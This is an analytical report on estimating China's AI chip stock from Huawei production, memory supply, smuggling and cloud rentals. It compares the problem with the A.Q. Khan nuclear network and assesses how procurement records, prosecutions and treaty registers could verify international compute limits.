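Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and about 140 such dies fit on a wafer. The dies come mostly from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which does not publish its yield, the share of dies that work. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. Epoch calculates that if 70% of small smartphone dies work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would. At the same defect rate, about 35% of the Ascend 950's dies would work.

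*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. If SMIC gave Huawei 10,000 of them a month, a year's wafers would be enough for about 2.9 million chips at a 35% yield (120,000 × 140 × 0.35 ÷ 2), 1.7 million at 20%, and 4.2 million at 50%. Customs records don't show the yield, and a factory can improve it without buying anything.

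Purchases also take time to affect output. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC in Taiwan.

### Dies from Taiwan, memory from Korea

Much of Huawei's output in 2025 depended on stockpiled foreign parts. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Epoch puts the cost at roughly $500 million and says Huawei bought through Sophgo, which Epoch calls a shell company. Sophgo has denied any business relationship with Huawei.

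Each Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, uses two of these dies, so the purchase could supply up to 1.45 million chips, or about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is almost eight times the computing power that Epoch attributes to the alleged Super Micro scheme, for about a fifth of the money. The dies were cheap because Huawei still had to package them and add memory, and an investigator who looked only for finished AI chips would have missed them.

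The memory came mostly from Samsung. BIS announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until the end of the month. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China between those dates. Chinese buyers obtained about 13 million stacks in all, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. SMIC and TSMC could supply dies for many more chips than that, so memory limited how many could be made.

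Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and Epoch later estimated 800,000. Epoch relies partly on SemiAnalysis's data, so the two figures are not fully independent. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 that year, about a quarter of either figure. He may have been counting only chips with Chinese-made dies.

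SemiAnalysis's own forecast for 2026 also seems to have been far too low. Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out and the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce only enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. Without smuggled memory, they thought, Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025. Epoch's estimate for Chinese HBM is similar, but it identifies three other sources of memory:

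| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory of a non-HBM type | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The HBM shortage does not affect half of the chips, because Huawei designed one version of the Ascend 950 to use slower memory similar to the kind in phones. Patel and colleagues had considered this option but thought such memory unsuitable for leading language models. The slower memory does make the chip worse at some tasks, but it would still count in full toward a limit measured in operations per second.

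Epoch's breakdown is uncertain too. Epoch inferred the type of memory partly from a purported photograph of the chip. It estimated smuggled HBM by assuming that unusual revenue increases at two distributors came from sales to China at $15 a gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative.

### When the inputs are made at home

The memory limit will loosen further as CXMT expands. Epoch estimates that Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 using only Chinese HBM. In an optimistic scenario for China's memory industry, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030. Sales records from Samsung and its competitors would then be almost useless for estimating how many chips Huawei was making.

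Analysts could instead look at imports of the machines that make chips and memory. *China Loads Up On US Chip Tools Via Southeast Asia Amid Supply Chain Shift* reports that China imported more than $42 billion of chipmaking equipment from Japan between 2020 and 2025, and $35 billion from the Netherlands. American equipment is harder to count because manufacturers ship some of it from factories in Singapore and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. The three largest American toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion from China in fiscal 2025, significantly more than customs data by country of origin show.

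Machines also give a much looser limit than memory does, because they last for years and can make many kinds of chips. If SMIC used all 45,000 advanced wafers a month for the Ascend 950, the formula would give more than 13 million chips a year at a 35% yield, about nine times Epoch's estimate for 2026. SMIC will not do that, since it also makes phone processors and chips for other companies, but an analyst could not rule it out from SMIC's equipment purchases.

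It may also be unclear which factory uses a machine. SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC buildings that US regulators treat as separate, though only one is on the Entity List. An overhead track carries wafers between them, so a machine lawfully delivered to one can work on wafers from the other. Chinese companies are also learning to make the machines themselves. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei created a company, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines. If it succeeds, equipment imports will also become a poor guide.

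### Renting chips abroad

Rented chips never appear in China's import records, because they stay in the cloud company's data centre abroad. A Chinese customer can train a model on them and then download it as a file.

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. In December 2025, Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 B200s. Those chips equal about 37,500 H100-equivalents, more than enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in a hundred days.

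In May 2026 Tan described such rentals as "perfectly legal", even in data centres inside the United States. BIS could have included conditions on remote access in its export licences but had not. The November 2026 rule now requires a licence for many of the larger rentals, so whether a rental is lawful may depend on its date and size.

ChinaTalk estimated rented capacity by giving each known project a range of possible sizes and adding an allowance for undiscovered projects. The largest uncertainty was a ByteDance cluster with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk asked the four main American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, but none would say. It estimates that rentals supply about 36% of China's AI computing power, while the Institute for Progress estimates 24%.

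King's lower figure of 670,000 comes from reports of particular rentals, and she thinks the true amount is probably close to it. For the upper figure, she started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. She subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips, then the capacity that American AI developers use. After some further adjustments, about 9 million remained, a total Chinese companies would reach only by renting every available chip.

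Connection delays seem unlikely to be a serious obstacle for Chinese companies using rented chips for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk doubts that such training is possible because of them. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and the user in China only has to send data and instructions.

American intelligence agencies may find rentals easier to trace than smuggled chips. US law lets them collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers, which are technically able to monitor what customers run. Tan thinks this is probably why Chinese companies prefer to rent in other countries.

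### Known owners and unknown addresses

Tracking chips worldwide could show how many are left for China to hold or rent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about 25%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. It also excludes chips from Alibaba, Cambricon and other smaller Chinese designers, because the ownership data covers only Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon chips. The middle total in the table above would put China's share at about 15%.

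These figures come mostly from company accounts and analysts' estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chipmakers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server manufacturer. The data therefore cannot show where a chip is or whether anyone has installed it.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) uses Epoch's data to examine how a state might hide computing power from an international agreement. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch had traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to a named company outside China. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese companies, and the remaining 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. The paper presents these figures as numbers of chips, but the total matches Epoch's figure in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is different.

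Epoch had identified the facilities for only 15% of the total, or about 3 million. It looked only for large data centres, so a more thorough search would find more. Still, it is much easier to learn that Microsoft or Google bought a chip than which building it is in.

### Estimates, lower bounds and upper bounds

A lower bound is the least compute a state could have, and an upper bound is the most. An estimate is a best guess, so the true total may be higher or lower, but people who discuss these totals often treat estimates as bounds. Even the top of a 90% range is not an upper bound, because the true total still has a 5% chance of being higher if the model is right.

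A lower bound is easier to establish than an upper bound because investigators only need good evidence for the chips they count. King's 670,000 is a lower bound if the reports behind it are accurate. For an upper bound, investigators must know that they have not missed any source. One overlooked stockpile can make the bound too low, as may have happened with Kessler's 200,000.

The argument for an upper bound depends on the small number of suppliers. The records of TSMC and the three big HBM makers could give a nearly complete count of foreign AI chips. Each of these chips that inspectors verify outside China lowers the number that could be in China. If they verified 19 million of 20.2 million chips outside China, China could have at most the other 1.2 million, plus any that its own companies made without TSMC.

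Koopmanschap and Barten apply similar reasoning to hidden data centres. They think analysts could trace most of the 4.5 million chips not yet assigned to a named company outside China, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. How low the bound goes depends on what an analyst is willing to accept:

| Chips the analyst treats as accounted for | Chips left over |
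|---|---|
| Those in identified facilities | About 17 million |
| Those with a named owner outside China | 4.5 million |
| Those, plus most of the rest | About 1 million |

Only the first row requires anyone to know where the chips are, and its figure of 17 million is too high to be useful. The second assumes that no named owner has hidden or lost any chips, which is a strange assumption when the aim is to find hidden ones. The third also assumes that chips nobody has traced yet will be traced. Even the first row is not a strict upper bound, because the 20.2 million is itself an estimate that omits several Chinese chipmakers.

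King's 9 million has the same weakness, because it starts from estimated sales. If actual sales were higher, Chinese companies could be renting more.

Analysts can still make a narrower claim if they state its conditions. For example, 13 million memory stacks are enough for at most about 1.6 million 910Cs, provided Huawei had no other suitable memory. Anyone who doubts the claim can look for other memory. An unconditional upper bound on China's total would require inspections inside China as well as production records from abroad. Without them, a limit of 3 million H100-equivalents would fall between the low and high totals in the first table, so purchase records could neither prove a violation nor rule one out.

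### The same problem with centrifuges

Libya's imports tightly limited the number of centrifuges it could build because it never received rotors for its main order. An analyst who knew this could ignore the casings aboard the BBC China and count rotors, much as analysts of Huawei counted memory stacks.

Libya's own workshop could have loosened that limit. If Libya had 20 tonnes of maraging steel and each rotor took two kilograms, including waste, it could have made at most 10,000 rotors. If it had also learned to make the steel, its imports would not have limited the number of rotors.

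Iran learned to make centrifuges. It had trouble making P-2 rotors from maraging steel, so it adapted the design to use carbon fibre, much as Huawei redesigned a chip to avoid HBM. An analyst who counted only imported steel would have underestimated what Iran could build. The IAEA later monitored Iran's centrifuge workshops directly, but Iran began restricting that monitoring in February 2021. The agency eventually reported that it had lost track of how many centrifuges and rotors Iran had.

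Nuclear inspectors can also check a declared enrichment plant by measuring the uranium that goes in and the enriched uranium that comes out, then calculating how much work the centrifuges did. A secret plant needs uranium too, which gives investigators another material to trace. AI chips need electricity, but so does everything else in a data centre, and a finished model does not show how many chips trained it.

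## Watching a network, stopping it and prosecuting it

Analysts learn most about what a state is buying while its suppliers are still in business, because each new order may lead them to another workshop, bank account or customer. But the goods keep arriving while the agency watches, so once it has found a network it has to decide how long to wait before it acts.

### What waiting costs

Suppose ten brokers each smuggle 1,000 chips a month, and investigators have identified four of them. If investigators arrest those four now, the other six will go on delivering 6,000 chips a month. If they wait six months, they will be able to identify and arrest eight, which cuts deliveries to 2,000 a month. The delay lets through an extra 24,000 chips, but the lower deliveries offset that within six months of the arrests.

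If investigators watch the network for another six months, the customer may get everything it needs before they act. A buyer who wanted 60,000 chips for one project would have received all of them before the first arrest. Waiting is even riskier when the network sells designs, because the customer needs only one copy.

Acting against a network also carries risks. Defendants may ask in court how investigators found them, which can expose an informant. Brokers who escape arrest learn which telephones, banks and routes to avoid.

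Investigators can sometimes seize the goods and keep watching the network. In Operation Gatekeeper, the Texas chip-smuggling case, agents secretly seized more than $30 million of equipment in New Jersey on 13 May 2025, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. They did not arrest the two men now awaiting trial until more than six months later. The agents could seize the goods because they were in the United States. Khan's suppliers were abroad, and American and British officials considered blowing up some of the plants in Malaysia before ruling it out.

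### Early chances to stop Khan

In 1972 Khan began working for an Amsterdam engineering firm that did research for Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. By 1975 his questions about centrifuges had made Dutch officials suspicious, and his employer moved him to less sensitive work. He left for Pakistan that December.

Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, told Dutch radio in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan because the agency wanted to follow him. He said the Americans had asked for restraint again in 1986. Lubbers was in a position to know, but he was speaking up to thirty years after the events, and his account shifted much of the blame from his own government to Washington.

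In *Shopping for Bombs*, a talk about his book on Khan, Corera (2006) suggests that the failure to stop Khan was less deliberate. He says people suspect that the Dutch security agencies and the CIA were watching Khan at the time but did not think he was worth stopping, since few believed a developing country could master enrichment. Both accounts could be true, because an agency that expected Khan to fail would have seen little danger in letting him go home.

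In 1983 an Amsterdam court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison for attempted espionage, because he had written to former colleagues asking for secret information. An appeal court overturned the conviction in 1985 because the authorities had not properly served him with the summons, and prosecutors did not try again.

By then Washington had another reason for restraint. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States relied on Pakistan to get weapons to the Afghan resistance. From 1985, US law allowed most aid to Pakistan to continue only if the president certified each year that the country did not have a nuclear device. Presidents did so until 1990, although Corera believes Pakistan effectively had the bomb by the late 1980s.

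European agencies were meanwhile watching the businessmen who supplied Khan. They monitored telephones and order books, and one supplier told Corera he knew they watched every deal he did with Khan. Yet the authorities were slow to notice that some of these men had begun selling to other countries, because they were looking for goods bound for Pakistan, not for sales from Dubai to Iran.

### What Iran and North Korea received

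The first known sale to Iran was in 1987. Khan was absent and received less than a quarter of the money, so the businessmen may have led the deal. Corera reports that Iran paid about $3 million for a set of designs, struggled to buy the parts itself, and returned around 1993 for complete machines. Tahir, Khan's broker in Dubai, reported the same price for the used centrifuges that Iran received in the mid-1990s. There may have been two similar payments, or one account may have attached the sum to the wrong deal. Iran's last known contact with the network was in 1999.

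North Korea got about two dozen centrifuges and some measuring equipment around 2000, according to estimates that RUSI cites. By then American and British intelligence were closely following Khan's business. They knew in 2000 that he was supplying Libya, but the network continued until the end of 2003.

The decision to wait after 2000 mainly allowed more equipment to reach Libya, which never got its centrifuges working. Most of what Iran is known to have bought arrived before the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had penetrated the network, so the blame for those sales falls on the earlier decades of inaction. North Korea made its purchases around the time the agencies penetrated the network, and nothing published shows whether they could have prevented them.

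Corera's *The nuclear shopping-mall* describes a vigorous argument between American and British officials in those years. Some wanted to keep watching to find all of Khan's customers, while others wanted to stop him quickly. The case for watching was strongest around 2000, when the agencies knew only part of the network and arresting a few traders would have left the rest at work. The agencies later learned about the Malaysian factory and the sale of a weapon design to Libya, and this knowledge helped them question the Libyans in 2003.

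Even after three years, the agencies did not know whether they had found every customer. Shortly before the network collapsed, eavesdroppers heard businessmen around Khan discussing a new deal, but Corera does not say who the buyer was. If the agencies had to identify every customer before acting, they would have waited indefinitely.

The agencies also could not easily have stopped Khan in 2000. He was a national hero in Pakistan, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the United States needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda. Officials later presented the delay as patient intelligence work, but part of it may have been a wait for the politics to change.

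### Khan's pardon

President Musharraf pardoned Khan in February 2004, the day after the televised confession, and confined him to his house in Islamabad. Pakistan refused to hand him over, and foreign investigators had to send their questions through Pakistan's intelligence service. The service had an interest in how he answered, because his dealings with North Korea probably involved other Pakistani officials.

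Khan could have been questioned about two matters that other sources could not settle, though he might have lied. Some members of the network said it had supplied Iran with the more advanced P-2 centrifuges, which Iran denied. In late 2005, IAEA inspectors in Iran also saw a document resembling one of Libya's papers on making a warhead. Iran said the network had provided the document without being asked. Khan withdrew his confession in 2008, and a Pakistani court lifted his house arrest in 2009. He died in 2021 without facing trial for the sales.

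### The trials of his suppliers

| Person | Country | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gotthard Lerch | Germany | Five and a half years in 2008, after a first trial collapsed |
| Urs Tinner | Switzerland | 50 months in 2012 |
| Marco Tinner | Switzerland | 41 months in 2012 |
| Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland | 24 months, suspended, in 2012 |
| Gerhard Wisser | South Africa | 18 years, suspended, in 2007 |
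| Daniel Geiges | South Africa | 13 years, suspended, in 2008 |
| Johan Meyer | South Africa | Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2004 and he became a witness |
| Buhary Syed Abu Tahir | Malaysia | Four years' detention without trial |

Urs and Marco Tinner did not go back to prison after they were sentenced in Switzerland, because Urs had already spent about 50 months in custody during the investigation and Marco about 41. Time in custody also counted towards Lerch's sentence. Wisser and Geiges avoided prison through plea agreements.

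Secret evidence weakened several of these cases. Lerch's first trial, in Mannheim, broke down in 2006 in a dispute over evidence the defence had not received. Prosecutors got much of their information from intelligence agencies and foreign governments, and a German court could not order any of these sources to open their files.

In the Tinner case, the Swiss government itself destroyed much of the evidence. Investigators had seized drawings for nuclear weapons and centrifuges along with ordinary business records. In November 2007 the government ordered all of it destroyed, but did not announce this until May 2008. It said that the designs could otherwise fall into the wrong hands. That fear was reasonable because the drawings were on computers and easy to copy, but it doesn't explain why the business records were destroyed too. A Swiss parliamentary committee later criticised destroying everything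 as disproportionate.

The files may also have been destroyed because of the Tinners' links with the CIA. Urs Tinner said he had been an informant, and American newspapers reported that the agency had paid the family millions of dollars. The Swiss government refused to let prosecutors pursue the family's alleged work for a foreign intelligence service. Destroying the files made an embarrassing trial less likely, though that does not prove it was the purpose. Copies of some of the papers turned up in the prosecutors' archives at the end of 2008. The case ended in a plea deal that did not require anyone from the CIA to testify.

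Export laws made long sentences unlikely even when prosecutors had the evidence. Many of the parts were not on any control list, so a supplier broke the law only if he knew what they were for. Legislators had often treated illegal exports as a customs or paperwork offence, rather than as help in building a nuclear weapon, and set light penalties.

Jurisdiction was also divided. Khan was in Pakistan and Tahir in Malaysia, while the German, Swiss and South African courts each dealt mainly with defendants in their own country. A prosecutor could prove that a man had made pipework or arranged for valves but still be unable to question the person who ordered them. Malaysia avoided the problem by holding Tahir under a security law that required no trial, so no court tested his account.

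### Prosecuting chip smugglers

American prosecutors have tougher laws and usually better evidence. The Export Control Reform Act allows up to 20 years in prison, as the Justice Department noted when it charged two people from the California company ALX Solutions in August 2025. Smugglers also discuss their business in writing. Gerut quotes messages from one court file in which a broker allegedly told his partner to delete every mention of China from a sales pitch, adding that "no one can hold it as evidence against us".

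Prosecutors in the case against Greg Lui, owner of the California company Earthmade, cite bank records and emails about an order for 27 H100 servers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). A packing list showed the servers going to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had been shipped to China. The newspaper could not reach Lui for comment.

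In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The table gives the latest publicly reported status of the main cases.

| Case | Defendants | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|
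| Operation Gatekeeper, Houston | Alan Hsu and Hao Global | Pleaded guilty in October 2025; sentencing set for February 2026 |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Houston | Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan | Pleaded not guilty; judge postponed the trial in June 2026 |
| Super Micro, New York | Willy Sun | Pleaded guilty; sentencing set for 8 September 2027 |
| Super Micro, New York | Wally Liaw | Pleaded not guilty; due in court on 3 May 2027 |
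| Super Micro, New York | Steven Chang | At large |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | Four people | Charged in November 2025 |
| Failed orders through Thailand | Stanley Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy English | Charged in March 2026 |
| Earthmade, Los Angeles | Greg Lui | Arrested on 1 October 2026 |

Few sentences are public so far. Clough (2026) reports in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* that on 12 June 2026 a federal court in California gave a Chinese national one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China. The extra day can shorten the time served, because federal prisoners earn credit for good conduct only on sentences of more than a year. With full credit, the defendant would serve about ten months.

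Courts can be much harsher. The Justice Department's *Engineer Sentenced to Over 5 Years in Prison* describes an earlier case in which Yi-Chi Shih received 63 months in prison and a $300,000 fine over chips with military uses. But Shih went to trial instead of pleading guilty, and the judge also ordered him to repay the tax authorities, so his sentence is a poor guide to what a cooperating chip broker can expect.

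### Trouble in the courtroom

A change of policy has hurt the Houston case. Hours after prosecutors announced the charges in December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reports that defence lawyers asked for records of the White House's deliberations, arguing that the records might help prove their client's innocence. Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to produce such records and indicated that he would dismiss the case if they did not. Prosecutors replied that the communications were privileged.

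Hoyt withdrew the demand on 15 June 2026 and postponed the trial, which was due to start that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). Prosecutors have a good legal answer, since the alleged exports took place months before the announcement and nobody had a licence for them. They may find it harder to persuade a jury that H200s in China are a grave danger now that the government has approved their sale there.

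A court has also excluded key evidence in one of the American cases. EconoTimes mentions the decision in its review of five prosecutions but does not identify the case or the evidence, so the damage to the prosecution is unclear. American judges can exclude genuine evidence if, for instance, agents obtained it through an unlawful search, but an analyst estimating how many chips reached China could still use it.

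Other defendants are beyond the reach of American courts. Chang lives in Taiwan, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, and the Chinese buyers in these cases are unlikely to face trial there unless they travel. Prosecutors therefore need people such as Sun, who has promised to testify if asked. He pleaded guilty to conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

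Investigations can also stall before anyone brings charges. Commerce paused its inquiry into Megaspeed at the Justice Department's request, and officials feared that the handover had delayed efforts to stop shipments to the company, according to a New York Times report cited in IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm*. Commerce says it followed its regulations.

### Penalties on companies

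Companies have paid far more than individuals. Gerut puts BIS's penalties and forfeitures for illegally sending semiconductor technology to China at nearly $420 million in the year to May 2026. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, accounts for $252 million of that because it shipped $126 million of equipment through a Korean subsidiary. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, agreed to pay BIS $95 million. These two penalties make up more than 80% of the total, and neither concerned finished AI chips.

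Commerce says its penalties across all export cases have risen 18-fold since the Biden administration. Much of that money comes from a couple of settlements, so the increase is a poor measure of the risk to an ordinary server distributor.

A company that thinks only about money will break the rules if the profit exceeds the expected penalty:

*profit > chance of being caught × penalty*

For large sales, US law caps the civil penalty at twice the value of the transaction, and Applied Materials paid that maximum. If a company makes a 30% profit on a sale, the expected fine at the maximum rate exceeds the profit once the chance of being caught is above 15%. Epoch's rough guess for chip smuggling was 25%, so a large company should be deterred even without counting legal fees and lost customers. The fine does much less to deter a front company that can't pay it.

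### Whether any of this deters smugglers

Criminologists generally find that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. Chip smugglers have reason to doubt that they will be punished, and punishment is slow. The Super Micro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, and Sun will not be sentenced until almost four years later. Greg Thomas, whose firm monitors the grey market in chips, told Gerut that "the money is just too good".

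American officials believe smuggling has grown despite the prosecutions, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which summarises a Bloomberg report from October 2026. Nvidia replied that progress at Huawei means Chinese buyers don't need smuggled hardware. The rising number of cases doesn't show whether smuggling has grown, because it could also be the result of having more investigators. Congress has given BIS an extra $44 million for enforcement, and the administration wants to double the export control workforce in fiscal 2027.

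The price of smuggled chips might be a better measure. Brokers should charge more if they think they are more likely to go to prison. But prices also depend on demand, which jumped when the United States restricted the H20. To isolate the effect of an arrest, researchers would need prices from the weeks before and after it, and nobody has published such a series.

Khan offered his designs to Iraq in 1990, but the Iraqis declined, apparently in part because they suspected a Western sting. Investigators may therefore deter some buyers simply by making it known that they run undercover operations.

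Prosecution has often failed to keep suppliers out of the trade. A Dutch court convicted Henk Slebos, a friend of Khan's from his student days, in 1985 for exporting an oscilloscope to Pakistan. Slebos stayed in business, and in 2005 another court sentenced him to a year in prison, with eight months suspended, for later shipments to Pakistan. Li Fangwei's missile-parts network kept adding front companies after the United States had sanctioned and indicted him.

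RUSI notes that nothing quite like Khan's network has appeared since 2003, probably in part because the network was broken up. But Iran and North Korea kept buying parts abroad for themselves, using methods that Khan had refined in the 1970s and 1980s. A chip broker is easier to replace than Khan was, because the customer does not need him for drawings or technical advice. A new trading company with a bank account and a plausible end user can place the next order.

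## Using procurement intelligence to verify a compute limit

Investigators have mostly traced covert purchases to stop a shipment or convict a smuggler. An inspector checking a compute limit would use the same records to look for chips that a state had not declared. Researchers have drafted several schemes for this, some partly modelled on nuclear inspections. How much of the nuclear experience applies depends on how AI chips differ from centrifuge parts.

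### Centrifuge parts and AI chips

| Feature | Centrifuge parts | AI chips | With chips, the advantage goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Many pumps, tubes and casings have ordinary uses | A server with eight H100s is plainly AI hardware | The verifier |
| Number of makers | Many machine shops can make most of the parts | A few firms make nearly all of the chips and memory outside China | The verifier |
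| Units needed | About 1,000 of the better machines for a bomb a year | From 16 chips to 100,000 or more, depending on the limit | The verifier if the limit is high, the violator if it is low |
| Size and value | Bulky and cheap: the Malaysian factory's order came to about $11 per kilogram of aluminium | Compact and expensive: a server costs about $2,300 per kilogram | The violator for freight, the verifier for payments |
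| Civilian demand | Large for some parts, tiny for rotors | Millions of chips a year | The violator |
| Serial numbers | Rare on machined parts | On every server and its main components | The verifier |
| Useful life | Often a decade or more | Usually a few years | The verifier, slightly |
| Remote use | Impossible, because the uranium has to be in the plant | Routine | The violator |

Most of the verifier's advantages apply once somebody has found a chip, while most of the violator's make chips harder to find. An inspector who opens a crate of H100s can send the serial numbers to the manufacturer, and nobody will dispute what the chips are, whereas a metal tube might be for a centrifuge or a rocket. But an order for a thousand H100s is routine for a cloud company, while an order for a thousand centrifuge rotors has almost no innocent explanation. The chips are also easier to move. A thousand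 H100s, in 125 servers, weigh about 16 tonnes, which one cargo plane could carry, whereas Libya's pipework from South Africa weighed 200 tons.

Inspectors who miss some chips can't just wait for them to become obsolete, because better algorithms let the same chips train more capable models. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of given ability to about a third each year. If that continued for four years, a hidden cluster could then train a model that would have needed 81 times as many chips at the start.

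### Looking for chips or for buildings

Inspectors could also search for the data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. The treaty also sets dates by which authorities should have found the existing clusters of each size. The table combines those dates and training times with Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of sites of each size.

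| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Date for finding it | What a searcher would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | A 10-megawatt site with large cooling equipment, unusual on so small a building |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |
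| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Two servers in a room |

The training times assume 8-bit numbers and chips running at half their rated speed. For the three smaller sizes, the dates roughly match the time a cluster would need to complete a forbidden training run. A cluster of 10,000 chips could nearly finish one before the inspectors arrived.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They rely on a small test in which image-classification software recognised every site above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the number of candidate sites also grows quickly as the limit falls. There are perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres in the world above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If a state hides its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten think we cannot rule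 out even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips rather than searching for data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the processors for advanced AI chips, while a state could divide 100,000 H100s among 20 sites and train one model across all of them. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a government could hide a site of that size. The split would make training less efficient, but a state willing to break a treaty could probably tolerate that. Searching for buildings would also waste inspectors' time, because more than 80% of the electricity used by data centres goes to work other than AI. Some of the buildings house classified networks that no government wants foreigners to see.

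They still recommend watching data centre construction. Factory records can show that 5,000 chips went missing, but someone has to find the building they are in to recover them.

### One diversion and two thresholds

The 74 servers from the Keelung order that allegedly reached China would hold 592 B300s. If a B300, like the similar B200, counts as about two and a half H100s, the diversion comes to about 1,480 H100-equivalents.

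The table compares this with the low limits in the draft treaty and the much higher ones in Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, as Koopmanschap and Barten list them. Aguirre's cap on computing speed, 10^20 operations a second, is about the combined speed of 100,000 H100s.

| | Draft treaty | Aguirre's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Largest permitted training run | 10^24 operations | 10^27 operations |
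| Time the diverted chips would need to exceed it | 8 days | 22 years |
| Limit on computing power | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | About 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| Diverted chips compared with that limit | 92 times as much | 1.5% |

This one order would be a serious violation of the draft treaty. It would hardly matter under Aguirre's upper limits, but he would also require a licence for computing above 10^18 operations a second, or about 1,000 H100s. Someone running all 74 servers together would therefore need a licence.

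The threshold also determines how many diversions investigators can miss before a state breaks the limit. A state would need about 68 orders of this size to assemble 100,000 H100-equivalents. If investigators had an independent 5% chance of catching each order, the chance that all 68 would escape detection would be about 3%. The state would need only one order to break the lower limit, and that order would escape 95% of the time. A well-protected network would escape more often than these figures suggest, but purchase records are still a much better check on a high threshold than on a low one.

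Under a cap of 3 million H100-equivalents on a country's total compute, the 74 servers would make up about 0.05% of the limit, far less than the error in any estimate of China's stock.

A high threshold may have to be lowered as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, a limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 11,000 after two years and 1,200 after four to keep covering models of the same ability. By then it would be well below the size that satellites reliably find. The draft treaty restricts research on AI algorithms partly to slow this decline.

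### What an agreement would add

Export investigators usually have nothing to compare their findings with, but the draft treaty would require each state to submit a register of every cluster above the limit within 120 days. The register would list the location, type and number of chips, and their serial numbers where available, and the state would update it at least every 90 days. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction, so a state could not remove working chips from it by declaring them broken.

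A register would make a single serial number much stronger evidence. The serial numbers on the Gigabyte rack in Shanghai could not show who had moved it there. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would not have to prove how a rack like that got there, because it would itself be a violation if it was missing from China's register. They could still trace front companies and invoices to look for more racks.

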